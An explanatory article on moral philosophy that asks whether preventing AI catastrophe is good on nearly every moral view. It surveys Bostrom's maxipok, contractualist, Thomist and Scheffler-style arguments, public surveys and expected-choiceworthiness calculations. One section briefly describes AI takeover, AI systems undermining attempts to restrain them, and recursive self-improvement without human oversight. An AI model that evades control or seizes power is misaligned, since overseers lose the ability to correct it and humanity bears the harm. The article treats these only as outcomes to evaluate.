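# Is preventing AI catastrophe good on nearly every moral view?

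## What does it mean to say that preventing AI catastrophe is good on nearly every moral view?

Moral philosophers disagree about what makes an outcome good and what makes an action right. Some of them think that nearly all of these views still support working to prevent a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, can support that work, and so can someone who thinks mainly about rights, duties or character. If they are right, a person who is unsure which view to accept would not need to decide before acting.

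1. Nobody knows which moral theory is true.
2. On nearly every plausible theory, an AI catastrophe would be very bad.
3. Preventing one is therefore a safe choice, worth making whichever of those theories is true.
4. Few other uses of money and effort have support this broad, so preventing AI catastrophe deserves priority over them.

The argument was originally about any disaster that would eliminate the intelligent beings on this planet, not AI in particular. The philosopher Theron Pummer stated it briefly but fully in a blog post, *Moral Agreement on Saving the World*. Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes, deontologists think some acts are wrong even when the outcome is good, and virtue ethicists start from good character. Pummer thinks all of them should agree that reducing the risk of such a disaster is very important. He also thinks that someone 90% sure of a theory that gives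 no reason to care about the risk would still have "pretty strong reason" to reduce it, because of the 10% chance that the theory is wrong.

Gavin Leech (2018), in *Existential risk as common cause*, gives a template for this argument. Someone for whom art is the only thing that makes life worth living has a reason to prevent the end of all life, because it would end every experience of art and prevent any more. The same reasoning applies if art is replaced with friendship, knowledge or justice.

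### Existential catastrophe and maxipok

How much the argument proves depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Most of the literature uses the vocabulary of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for desirable development. Extinction is premature if it happens before technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation has nearly as much productive power and control over nature as is feasible. "Earth-originating intelligent life" is broader than the human species, and Bostrom uses "humanity" in the same broad sense, so it would include descendants who had altered their own biology beyond recognition.

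Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into four classes. In human extinction, humanity dies out before technological maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity, because civilisation collapses for good, levels off, or keeps collapsing and recovering. In flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that permanently limits the future to a small part of the value it could have had. One of his examples is a rich and capable machine civilisation in which nothing is conscious. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, but later developments permanently ruin them. An observer could identify extinction or stagnation from the facts alone, but would need to make a value judgement to call a future flawed or ruined.

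Bostrom ranks these risks above others on the basis of an expected-value calculation. Suppose that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. A project that lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, then has an expected value of 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. If minds can run on computers and civilisation spreads through space, his lower bound rises to 10⁵² lives, and the expected value of the project grows in proportion. Bostrom explicitly assumes that lives usually have significant positive value, that their values add up, and that a life counts the same whether or not it has already begun.

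From this Bostrom drew a rule of thumb he called maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He proposed it for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole, but wrote that "at best, maxipok is a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion", since there are other moral ends than preventing existential catastrophe. He also distinguished it from maximin, the principle of choosing the act with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction always remains, so a follower of maximin would have to plan as if extinction were coming anyway, which Bostrom says would mean enjoying the time left. Even as a rule of thumb, maxipok has critics, including MacAskill and Assadi (2026) in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*.

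### Five outcomes under one word

In a reply to readers, Pummer said he meant a disaster that wipes out all sentient life on Earth within a short time, such as a large asteroid impact or an extreme nuclear war. AI might conceivably do the same. But people who talk about AI catastrophe usually mean a wider range of outcomes, and moral views that agree about the asteroid do not necessarily agree about all of these. We need to distinguish at least five.

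The outcome closest to Pummer's case is extinction in which everyone dies and no artificial successor remains. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a one-sentence open letter from 2023, calls for making the prevention of extinction "a global priority".

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems that do not share human aims permanently take control from humanity, whether or not humans survive. It might lead to a civilisation of machines that lasts for millions of years. These machines would be intelligent and would have originated on Earth, so intelligent life in Bostrom's sense would continue. Whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe would then depend on how valuable their civilisation was. AI could also gain control without force. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts people passively ceding control to AI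 as a loss of control, alongside AI systems undermining attempts to restrain them.

Instead, a small group of humans might remain in charge. A government or company with sufficiently capable AI could watch everyone and no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, so it could become impossible to remove. This would be a case of lock-in, a state of values, institutions or power that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. In an essay reported by The Irish Times (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, warned of "a global totalitarian dictatorship" and of AI that might "go rogue and overpower humanity". In Bostrom's scheme, an entrenched regime would count as permanent stagnation if it blocked further technology, and could count as flawed realization if it did not.

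Astronomical suffering differs from the other outcomes because it can occur within several of them. The risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed so far is usually called an s-risk. A machine civilisation, a dictatorship, or a future that looked like a success to those running it might cause such suffering. Leech mentions, as possible sources, ordinary ecosystems spread to other planets and simulations of people so detailed that the simulated people matter morally. Bostrom's definition measures a catastrophe by the good it prevents, so it does little to distinguish an empty future from a hellish one. He noted that some states may be much worse than death and labelled them "hellish severity", but left them out of his paper.

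The last case is mass death followed by recovery. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) describes one misuse of AI in which someone creates and spreads a disease that kills most of the world's population. If the survivors rebuilt, this would not be an existential catastrophe, and it would count as an "OK outcome" in the technical sense used by maxipok. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because killing the last 1% would also prevent the rest of human history.

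Some of these possibilities are now ordinary policy matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose advisory panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, has a section on scenarios in which AI systems escape anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It says that experts disagree about how likely and how severe such scenarios are, but that managing them could require substantial preparation. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI that builds better AI with nobody in a position to check it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) is more sceptical and rates the plausibility of loss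 of control as weak, though it also supports continued monitoring.

### The families of moral theory

Many people think that human extinction would be terrible, but Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that there is "less agreement on exactly why". Billions of people will die, many badly and early, even if humanity never goes extinct. The difference seems to be that, without extinction, others will outlive them. Much of the disagreement between moral theories is about how much that difference matters.

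On the total view, an outcome is better the greater its sum of wellbeing, including the wellbeing of people who exist only because of our choice. Extinction is then bad mostly because of the lives that never begin, since Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives far outnumber the eight billion or so people who would die. This conclusion depends on future lives being good on the whole, because preventing mostly miserable lives would count in favour of extinction.

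On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so failing to create happy people is no loss. The deaths of people now alive still count, but the absence of the 10¹⁶ possible future people does not. Pummer still considers the case for reducing the risk very strong, partly because life-extension technology might give many people now alive very long and very good lives, which they would lose in a catastrophe.

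Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering much more weight than creating happiness, or absolute priority over it. They fit the argument poorly, since extinction would end suffering too. One reader pointed out to Leech that his template can also support the opposite conclusion, because replacing art with suffering, cruelty or injustice makes the end of all life seem welcome. Leech replied that few people hold avoiding such evils as their primary value. The reader answered that more people probably agree about the evils than about the goods, and that the real question is how to weigh them.

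Rights-based views start from claims that each person has against others, such as the claim not to be killed or subjugated. A larger total of wellbeing elsewhere does not simply cancel these claims. Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by someone. They usually compare individuals' objections one at a time rather than adding them together. Both kinds of theory give people now living a strong complaint against anyone who gambles with their lives. They also restrict what anyone may do to prevent a catastrophe. Pummer allows for this by claiming the agreement of non-consequentialists only where reducing the risk does not significantly involve harming others or damaging one's own character.

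Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which of these theories is correct, not about facts, so even a complete forecast of what AI will do would not resolve it. Bostrom uses an example to show how it can still guide action. An event would reduce biodiversity and have no other significant effect. You are unsure whether biodiversity has value for its own sake, so you are unsure whether the event would be bad, but you are sure that it would not be good. This gives you a reason to prevent it. The example works because no theory you take seriously favors the event. Somebody who gives real credence to a suffering-focused view may not be able to say that about an AI catastrophe.

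The strength of the claim therefore depends on which views "nearly" leaves out. Pummer claims agreement only among "minimally plausible" views. He excludes crude egoism, describes views that weigh suffering much more heavily than happiness as fairly implausible, and grants that the convergence depends on what future lives will probably be like. Leech lists people whom his own argument does not reach, including nihilists, antinatalists, people whose duties to those close to them outweigh any number of strangers, and people who think they must honour a value in their own conduct but need not promote it in the world. A stricter test for plausibility makes the agreement look wider, and anyone who holds an excluded view will want to know why it was excluded.

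### Three claims that "robust" can make

Writers often call a conclusion robust if it holds across many theories. In the case of AI catastrophe, "robust" can refer to any of three claims, each stronger than the last, and the numbered argument depends on all three.

The weakest kind of agreement is that the outcome is bad, which leaves open what anyone should do about it. This agreement also has to be checked separately for each outcome, since a theory on which extinction is terrible may give no clear verdict on a flourishing machine civilisation. Even Bostrom denies that existential catastrophes are bad by definition, because one might prevent another that was certain to happen and would have been worse.

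Moral theories agree on direction when every theory considered holds that an action makes things better rather than worse. That judgment depends on facts as much as values. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits, based partly on a measure called pretraining loss, and commit not to cross each one until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring their systems. Kaplan wants to collaborate on shared measures but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Two people could condemn an AI takeover equally and still disagree about whether such a limit would make one less likely. A policy can also reduce one danger while increasing another. Bostrom warned that worldwide monitoring strong enough to stop every misuse of a dangerous technology would create serious existential risks of its own, including a repressive regime that never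 ends. Someone who fears that regime more than an AI takeover could doubt that such monitoring would make things better overall.

The strongest claim is agreement on priority, meaning that every theory considered ranks the action above other uses of the same resources. *Ethics of existential risk*, a reference article on the EA Forum, a site about doing the most good with limited means, warns that writers do not always distinguish this from the question of whether an action is good at all. The post *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* illustrates the difference with a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and averting a 1% chance of a nuclear war that kills all ten billion people alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives. Someone who counts only the present generation may be indifferent between the two, while someone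 who also counts the generations that would never be born ranks preventing the war far higher, although both think preventing it is good. Leech says his template is interesting only if it gets from "good" to "the most important thing to do", and Pummer told readers who asked about this that he had left open how important the work is relative to other things people could be doing.

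## Why do such different moral traditions seem to agree?

Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives will persuade only people who accept its assumptions about value. In the same paper, he listed several outlooks that don't rely on these assumptions but that he thought also support preventing existential catastrophe.

He gives most space to the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks of humanity's future as a vast project, or a network of overlapping projects, that people generally share. The project includes the hope for a more just society, the search for knowledge, the arts, and people's hopes for their children and grandchildren. Adams writes that "we owe, I think, some loyalty to this project". He compares the project to a single life, whose overall shape matters to the person living it in a way that no isolated experience does. An existential catastrophe would end the project or leave it little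 room to develop.

A catastrophe would frustrate many strong preferences, which matters to anyone who judges outcomes by whether people get what they want. Someone who wants informed democratic deliberation to settle public policy would support prevention if most people came to favour it on reflection. Bostrom thinks they would, even if future people get no say. We may also have a duty to our ancestors to pass on what they left us. Many religious believers would expect God to be displeased if humans destroyed his creation, whether on purpose or through negligence.

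Bostrom also argues from smaller harms to larger ones. If a small genocide is wrong and a large one is no less wrong, then omnicide, the killing of everyone, is presumably wrong too. And if we have some reason to prevent a natural disaster that would kill a few people, and more reason to prevent one that would kill many, we presumably have even more reason to prevent one that would kill everyone.

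Some of these arguments support less than they seem to. Genocide is deliberate, while an AI catastrophe might well be an accident, so the comparison with natural disasters is more relevant. But that comparison shows only that our reason to prevent a disaster grows with the number of deaths, not that killing the last 1% of humanity would be worse than killing any other 1%. The argument from preferences depends on what people want. If they mostly want things for themselves and their families over the next few decades, a catastrophe in two hundred years would frustrate few of the preferences that exist today.

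In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord groups similar reasons into five foundations for concern about existential risk. The first is the present, since a catastrophe could kill everyone now alive. The second is the future and what humanity might achieve in it. The third is the past, since we cannot return what earlier generations gave us but can pass it on. For the fourth, Ord treats humanity as an agent with its own virtues and vices, so a civilisation that runs large risks with its survival is imprudent, as a person would be. The fifth is cosmic significance. If there is no other intelligent life, our extinction would leave nobody to understand the universe. In a passage that Finneron-Burns quotes in *‘Humanity’*, Ord says that humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons.

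Not all five apply to every catastrophe. A disease that killed 99% of humanity would be nearly as bad as extinction if we looked only at the present, but much less bad if we looked at the future or the cosmos. An asteroid that nobody could have foreseen would reveal no vice. Ord's list shows many ways to care about human survival, but we need more detailed accounts to know how much each one requires of us.

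### Valuing humanity for its own sake

In *Why worry about future generations?* (2018), Samuel Scheffler thinks that what we already care about can explain much of our concern for the future. He describes four kinds of reason. Reasons of interest arise because much of what people do now, such as medical research that will take decades to produce results, would lose its point if nobody came after them. Reasons of love come from love of humanity itself. Reasons of valuation arise because valuing something, such as a musical tradition, partly means wanting it to last. Reasons of reciprocity arise because later generations help to give our lives their point, so we owe them something in return. In a review of the book, Hilary Greaves explains that Scheffler finds the broadly utilitarian account misleading because it suggests that we care about future generations only out of moral duty.

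For Scheffler, then, extinction would destroy things that we value, and expecting it would already take some of the meaning out of the lives of people now alive. These are strong reasons to prevent extinction, but most of them are not duties. They also compete with other reasons of the same kind. A person who loves humanity may also love her daughter and her home town, and she cannot use Scheffler's four categories to decide how to divide her money among them.

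Johann Frick (2017) comes closer to a moral requirement. In *On the survival of humanity*, he argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not only for its usefulness. He bases this on human capacities such as language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons and a sense of history. Frick thinks we have a reason to make humanity last without having a reason to make it more numerous. We can cherish and protect a thing without wanting more things like it. He objects to the rival view that we should ensure survival because it allows more happy people to live. On that view, it would make no difference whether many trillions of people lived all at once and died out, or the same number lived over a much longer period.

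Finneron-Burns objects that we can preserve the Great Sphinx without building another one, but humans die, so humanity is more like a forest, which disappears unless new trees replace the old. If final value belongs to individual humans, and respecting it never requires us to create more of them, then we could respect it while letting humanity die out. She reports that Frick does not intend this conclusion, and her comparison suggests how he could avoid it. We might have to create enough people to keep humanity going without having to create as many as possible, just as a forester has to plant enough trees to keep the forest going but does not have to cover the country with them.

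That answer means giving up Bostrom's numbers as a measure of the loss. If what matters is that humanity continues, a future with 10¹⁶ lives is not a million times more worth protecting than one with 10¹⁰. Frick can think extinction would be terrible without accepting that a tiny reduction in its probability outweighs saving a million people.

Frick's reason also depends on how well people live. He wants humanity to survive "in a flourishing state", not just to endure grim conditions. Owen Clifton thinks utilitarians have trouble explaining this difference. In a paper announced by Queen's University, he points out that losing a utopia seems terrible but losing a dystopia does not, even though the dystopia may contain more net happiness.

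### What a contractualist can object to

Contractualists leave most of this out when they ask whether causing extinction would be wrong, because they count only objections that individuals could make on their own behalf. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four possible objections: extinction would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. A civilisation is not a person, so nobody can object on its behalf, and people who never exist have no complaint about never existing. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, dispute what she and Frick assume about merely possible people.

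If Finneron-Burns is right, it matters a great deal how extinction happens. The makers of an AI system that killed everyone would wrong each of its victims. But if everybody freely decided not to have children, lived to old age and was not distressed about being among the last, nobody would have a complaint, even though the species would end. A contractualist could still agree with Scheffler that this would be a sad end, since contractualism covers only what people owe to each other, not everything worth caring about.

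The contractualist duty not to cause extinction by killing people is very strict, because few objections are stronger than an objection to being killed. But the duty not to kill half of humanity is strict for the same reason. On this view, the loss of the future adds to the wrong only through the distress it causes people who see it coming.

### A Thomist duty of care

Stefan Riedener derives a strict duty from very different premises, those of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (2021), he considers only cases in which humanity causes its own extinction and no other intelligence replaces it. He finds three things wrong with such an extinction.

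- Aquinas thought that natural human inclinations reveal God's purposes for us, and one of these is to have and raise children. Individuals may remain celibate, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue. If it drove itself extinct, it would fail in that duty completely and irreversibly.
- Extinction through technology would also be a case of pride, which Aquinas considered the worst of sins. We would have overestimated our control over what we had made, and we would have taken a decision about life and death that belongs to God.
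- Humans are the only bodily creatures made in God's image. Without them, creation would lose its most valuable part. For a utilitarian, a world of flourishing societies differs only in degree from a world with one lizard enjoying the sun. For Aquinas it is a difference in kind.

A believer might reply that God will not let this happen, or that nobody intends it. Riedener answers that Christians who trust in God still have to stop at red lights. As for intentions, Aquinas did think it could be permissible to cause a harm that one foresees but does not intend, if the intended good is in proportion to the harm and could not be achieved without it. But someone who kills by accident is still guilty if he did not take "due care". Riedener's example is a driver who speeds over a pedestrian crossing to get to a faculty meeting on time. The harm does not have to be likely. It is wrong to throw stones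 off a cliff even if they would hit somebody below only 5% of the time.

Riedener thinks that reducing the risk of extinction is a perfect negative duty, like the duty not to kill. We cannot make up for neglecting it by giving more to the poor, and it is no weaker because the victims live far in the future. But while a utilitarian might have to kill an innocent scientist if that reduced the risk, a Thomist may not kill, lie or steal to reduce it.

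This conclusion is stronger than Scheffler's or Frick's, but it depends on Riedener's claim that the available precautions would hardly reduce the benefits of new technology. That claim is plausible for academic research on safety, but less so for a long halt to AI development, which would delay whatever benefits AI can bring. Applying Aquinas's test of proportion to a halt would require us to estimate how large those benefits and the risk are.

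### Imposing a risk and failing to prevent one

Riedener also asks what humanity ought to do collectively, not what any one person ought to do. This matters because a negative duty is a duty not to do something oneself. The driver's duty not to speed over the crossing is negative, but a neighbour's duty to pay for a speed bump would not be. If humanity is a single agent, paying for AI safety research is like checking our own brakes. But if it is not, a nurse who donates to that research is protecting people from something that an AI company is doing. That looks more like charity, and Aquinas thought that in charity we should favour people who are closer to us.

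Anyone who thinks in terms of rights has to make the same distinction. A company that builds an AI system with a real chance of killing everyone exposes about eight billion people to that risk, and hardly any of them have agreed to it. They can object simply because they do not want to die, without appealing to future generations or the value of humanity.

People cannot object to every risk they have not agreed to, or nobody could drive a car or fly a plane over a town. Contractualists usually permit such activities if the risk to each person is small, the people responsible take reasonable precautions, and those at risk share in the benefits. An AI company could offer the same defence, for instance by pointing to the diseases that AI might cure. But aviation can kill a few people every year while the risk to each person stays tiny. Extinction would kill everyone at once, so a 1% chance of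 it means a 1% chance of death for everyone alive at the time. A government might consent on its citizens' behalf, but it has no authority to consent for the people of other countries.

A company can fulfil this duty by not building the system. A duty to prevent the catastrophe is harder to fulfil for someone who has nothing to do with AI, since it takes money or work. Most non-consequentialists accept that we have some duty to help others, but they let people largely choose whom to help and how much to give. A donor who pays for malaria nets instead of AI safety research has not violated anyone's rights. Governments fall between companies and uninvolved individuals, because they have a special responsibility to protect their citizens, including from companies.

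These views therefore most clearly support the demand that AI developers not gamble with other people's lives, and give much less support to the claim that everyone else should put AI safety ahead of other good causes.

### Do most people think extinction is uniquely bad?

Moral philosophers are a small and unusual group, but Bostrom's democratic argument depends on what everyone else would think. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. They then tested Parfit's claim that most people see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people than between that war and extinction.

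The researchers asked 1,251 British participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. Choosing the last two meant that they considered extinction uniquely bad.

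Each participant saw one of five versions, assigned at random. One was plain. In another the victims were zebras, and in a third the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them. A fourth reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences. The last said that, unless humanity died out, it would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression. The researchers repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans. They ran only the plain and utopian versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

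| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | Existential risk as top cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Infertility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

*Share of those giving the expected ranking who considered extinction uniquely bad, in the experiments of Schubert and colleagues.*

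Parfit was right about most people. Schubert and colleagues think that participants focused on the immediate victims and neglected the long-term consequences, which fits the higher figures for zebras and for the reminder. The infertility version had a clear effect in Britain, but the smaller effect in the US was not statistically significant. The utopian version is harder to interpret, because participants were both prompted to think about the future and told it would be wonderful. Nobody can promise that about the real future, which the Americans in the first study expected to be only about as good as the present. The reminder without the promise persuaded about half of the British participants and fewer of the Americans.

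Later surveys asked about priorities more directly. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 66% to 70% of respondents in two American samples and one Chinese sample considered extinction bad, though they did not repeat Parfit's comparison. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those dying, which are close to several of Ord's foundations.

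When the researchers asked 185 Americans about extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when they asked 251 others to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above transportation and car crashes.

These people thought extinction was likely enough to worry about. The median estimate of its chance this century was 5% among Americans and 15% among Chinese participants. The median chance at which they said prevention should become the top priority was 30% and 40%, respectively. In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues first asked some participants the same question about a risk to a city of a million people. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but had no significant effect on how participants ranked it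 against other issues. Ten to fifteen minutes of training in expected value did not change their priorities either.

Bostrom's democratic argument is about what people would favour after reasonable deliberation, which a short training exercise does little to test. For now, the public seems to agree with the philosophers that extinction would be bad, but to disagree with Bostrom about how far preventing it should take priority over other goals. Bostrom himself, after surveying a range of ethical outlooks, concludes that many of them support reducing existential risk, but he concedes that moral theories may differ substantially over how bad a catastrophe would be and what priority we should give to preventing one.

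## What does such agreement justify when we are unsure which theory is right?

Suppose Bostrom is right that many moral theories support reducing existential risk to some extent. A person unsure which theory is true still has to decide where to send her money. How much the agreement helps her depends on the rule she uses to decide.

She can go wrong by following only the theory she thinks most likely, as Newberry and Ord (2021) show in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Suppose she is 90% sure of utilitarianism and 10% sure of egoism, but finds ten versions of utilitarianism equally plausible. Each version gets 9%, so egoism is the single theory she thinks most likely. She would then act selfishly, even though she is 90% sure that she shouldn't. A better rule would take account of every theory she finds plausible.

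### Dominance

One option dominates another if at least one theory ranks it higher and no theory ranks it lower. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and a vegetarian risotto equally. She doubts that animals matter morally, but she isn't sure. The risotto is better if they matter and no worse if they don't, so she should order it. She doesn't need to work out how likely it is that animals matter, or how much.

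Bostrom's biodiversity example has the same form. In real choices, though, each option usually has something in its favor. If Jane prefers the taste of foie gras, then foie gras is the better choice on the view that animals don't matter, and neither dish dominates. MacAskill and colleagues therefore think the dominance argument for vegetarianism "will almost never apply". Even a small cost is enough to block it. They calculate that a vegetarian diet costing an extra $1.53 a week would add up to about $3,200 over forty years, which was then the estimated cost of saving a life in a poor country. Someone who believes in strong duties to the poor might therefore rank the cheapest diet above the vegetarian one. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, had already complained that philosophers drew practical lessons from moral uncertainty "too simplistically".

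The same problem arises for a donor choosing between AI safety research and malaria nets. Every theory she considers may favor funding the research over leaving the money in the bank. This agreement on direction means that the research dominates the bank account. But the research does not dominate the nets if even one of those theories favors the nets, however unlikely she thinks that theory is.

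Agreement on direction is also quite common. MacAskill and colleagues use it to argue that an uncertain person should give some extra weight to family and friends, to people who are badly off, to the relief of suffering, and to art and nature. In each case some plausible views favour the extra weight and, they think, no reasonable view favours the opposite. These arguments can all be right, but we can't follow all of them with the same dollar. These examples are a problem for the last step of the argument for giving priority to preventing AI catastrophe, which assumed that few other causes have such broad support.

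### Expected choiceworthiness

When no option dominates, we have to weigh the theories against each other. MacAskill and colleagues start from the case of a doctor, Susan, whose patient has one of two conditions that she thinks are equally likely. Two of her drugs would each cure one condition but kill him if he has the other. A third would almost cure him in either case. Susan should prescribe the third drug, even though she is certain that it is not the best one for him.

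They think we should treat moral uncertainty in the same way and choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons the theory gives for choosing it. To find the expected choiceworthiness of an option A, we multiply its score on each theory by our credence in that theory, then add up the results:

EC(A) = p₁ × CW₁(A) + p₂ × CW₂(A) + … + pₙ × CWₙ(A)

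Here p₁ is our credence in the first theory and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on that theory. The numbers in this example are only illustrative. A donor can spend a sum on preventing AI catastrophe or on near-term aid to poor people. Leaving the money unspent scores zero.

| Theory | Credence | Prevention | Near-term aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 0.4 | 100 | 1 |
| Person-affecting view | 0.3 | 2 | 5 |
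| Suffering-focused view | 0.2 | 20 | 3 |
| Rights-based view | 0.1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Expected choiceworthiness** | | **44.9** | **2.8** |

*An illustrative choice under moral uncertainty.*

Prevention scores 0.4 × 100 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 3 = 44.9. Aid scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.8. All the individual scores are positive, so the theories agree that both options are good. They disagree on priority, because the person-affecting view ranks aid first and the rights-based view ranks the two equally. Prevention therefore does not dominate aid, but its weighted score is still much higher.

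Suppose the suffering-focused view counts against prevention, because a civilisation that survived might create a great deal of suffering. If we change its score from 20 to −200, the total for prevention falls to 0.9 and aid wins. If we change it to −100, the total is 20.9 and prevention wins. The two options tie when the score is −190.5.

At both −100 and −200, the total view ranks prevention first, the person-affecting and suffering-focused views rank aid first, and the rights-based view is neutral. Yet prevention wins at −100, with the support of only one theory out of four, and loses at −200. The result depends on how much each theory puts at stake, weighted by our credence in it, and not on how many theories agree.

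We can test how much a result depends on one theory by leaving that theory out. In the original table, prevention beats aid whichever theory we leave out. Without the total view, for example, it wins by 4.9 to 2.4. If the suffering-focused score is −100, however, leaving out the total view makes aid win by 2.4 to −19.1. Prevention wins in both cases when every theory is included, so a donor who knew only that it had won could not tell whether the result depended on the total view.

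### How can we compare stakes between theories?

The table treats a point on one theory as worth the same as a point on another. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, show why this is a problem. Suppose one population has four people, each with a wellbeing of 50, and another has sixteen people, each with a wellbeing of 25. The average view, which ranks populations by their average wellbeing, puts the first ahead by 25. The total view puts the second ahead by 200, so someone who gives each view a credence of one half would apparently have to prefer the second. But if we multiplied all the average view's numbers by a million, that person would have to prefer the first, even though the view's rankings and the relative sizes of its differences would be unchanged.

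One solution is to use something that two theories agree about as a common unit. The total view and a person-affecting view can agree about the value of making an existing person better off, and disagree only about whether future people count as well. But there may be more than one natural choice of unit. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who thinks ordinary morality gives human welfare 10,000 times as much weight as animal welfare, but who takes seriously the view that the two count equally. Equal weight could mean that chickens matter as much as we thought people did, or that people matter as little as we thought chickens did. Eating chicken is a grave moral risk only on the first reading.

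Another solution is to give each theory equal influence, for example by setting its best option to 1 and its worst to 0. In the illustrative case where the suffering-focused score is −100, aid then beats prevention by 0.5 to 0.4, whereas prevention won by 20.9 to 2.8 on the original scale.

Oddly, adding an option that none of the four theories ranks first can reverse the equal-say method's result. Suppose we add the option of leaving the money unspent. Prevention is then no longer the worst option on the person-affecting view, so its score there rises from 0 to 0.4. After we rescale the other theories too, prevention now beats aid by 0.62 to 0.604. Greaves and Ord recognise this dependence on the available options as a formal problem. We could avoid it by rescaling over all possible options, but they think that set is hard to define precisely.

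### Why the total view wins when populations are large

Greaves and Ord ask what happens under expected choiceworthiness, which they call expected moral value, as the number of people at stake grows. They leave open which method of comparison is correct. In one of their cases, we choose between a safe option and a risky one that makes the present generation slightly better off but might prevent any later generation from existing. As the possible future population grows, the advantage of the safe option on the total view grows without limit. On the rival theories they consider, any advantage of the risky option stays below some fixed limit. On a person-affecting view, for example, only the modest gain to people alive now counts, and that gain stays the same size however many people might come later.

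If the future is large enough, the total view therefore decides the matter for anyone who gives it any credence above zero. Greaves and Ord say that it "overpowers" the other theories. To see whether this might happen in practice, they make some assumptions:

- Humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people in each century, each living for a hundred years. That makes 70 trillion future lives.
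- The present generation can reduce the probability of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000, which on the total view is worth 700 million lives.
- This would cost each of the seven billion people now alive 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing, which is equivalent to seven million lives.

The total view favours safety by 693 million lives, and the person-affecting view favours the risky option by seven million. The ratio is 99 to 1, so safety wins if our credence in the total view is more than about 1% of our credence in person-affecting views. In this model, extinction means that nobody else is born, so nobody now alive dies early. Counting early deaths would add a person-affecting reason for safety, but a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing seven billion people is equivalent to at most 70,000 lives, far fewer than the seven million by which the person-affecting view favours the risky option.

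The ratio of 99 to 1 comes from using the wellbeing of existing people as the common unit. Greaves and Ord write that "all bets are off" under methods that give theories equal influence.

The theory that prevails may be another critical-level view rather than the total view. Critical-level views count an additional life as an improvement only if its wellbeing is above some threshold, and the total view is the special case in which the threshold is zero. Greaves and Ord show that expected choiceworthiness combines all our credence in such views into a single view, whose threshold is the credence-weighted average of theirs. For example, a 40% credence in the total view and a 10% credence in a view with a threshold of α have the same effect as a 50% credence in a view with a threshold of α/5. The combined view strongly favours survival if the wellbeing of future lives is mostly above its threshold,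 and strongly favours extinction if it is mostly below.

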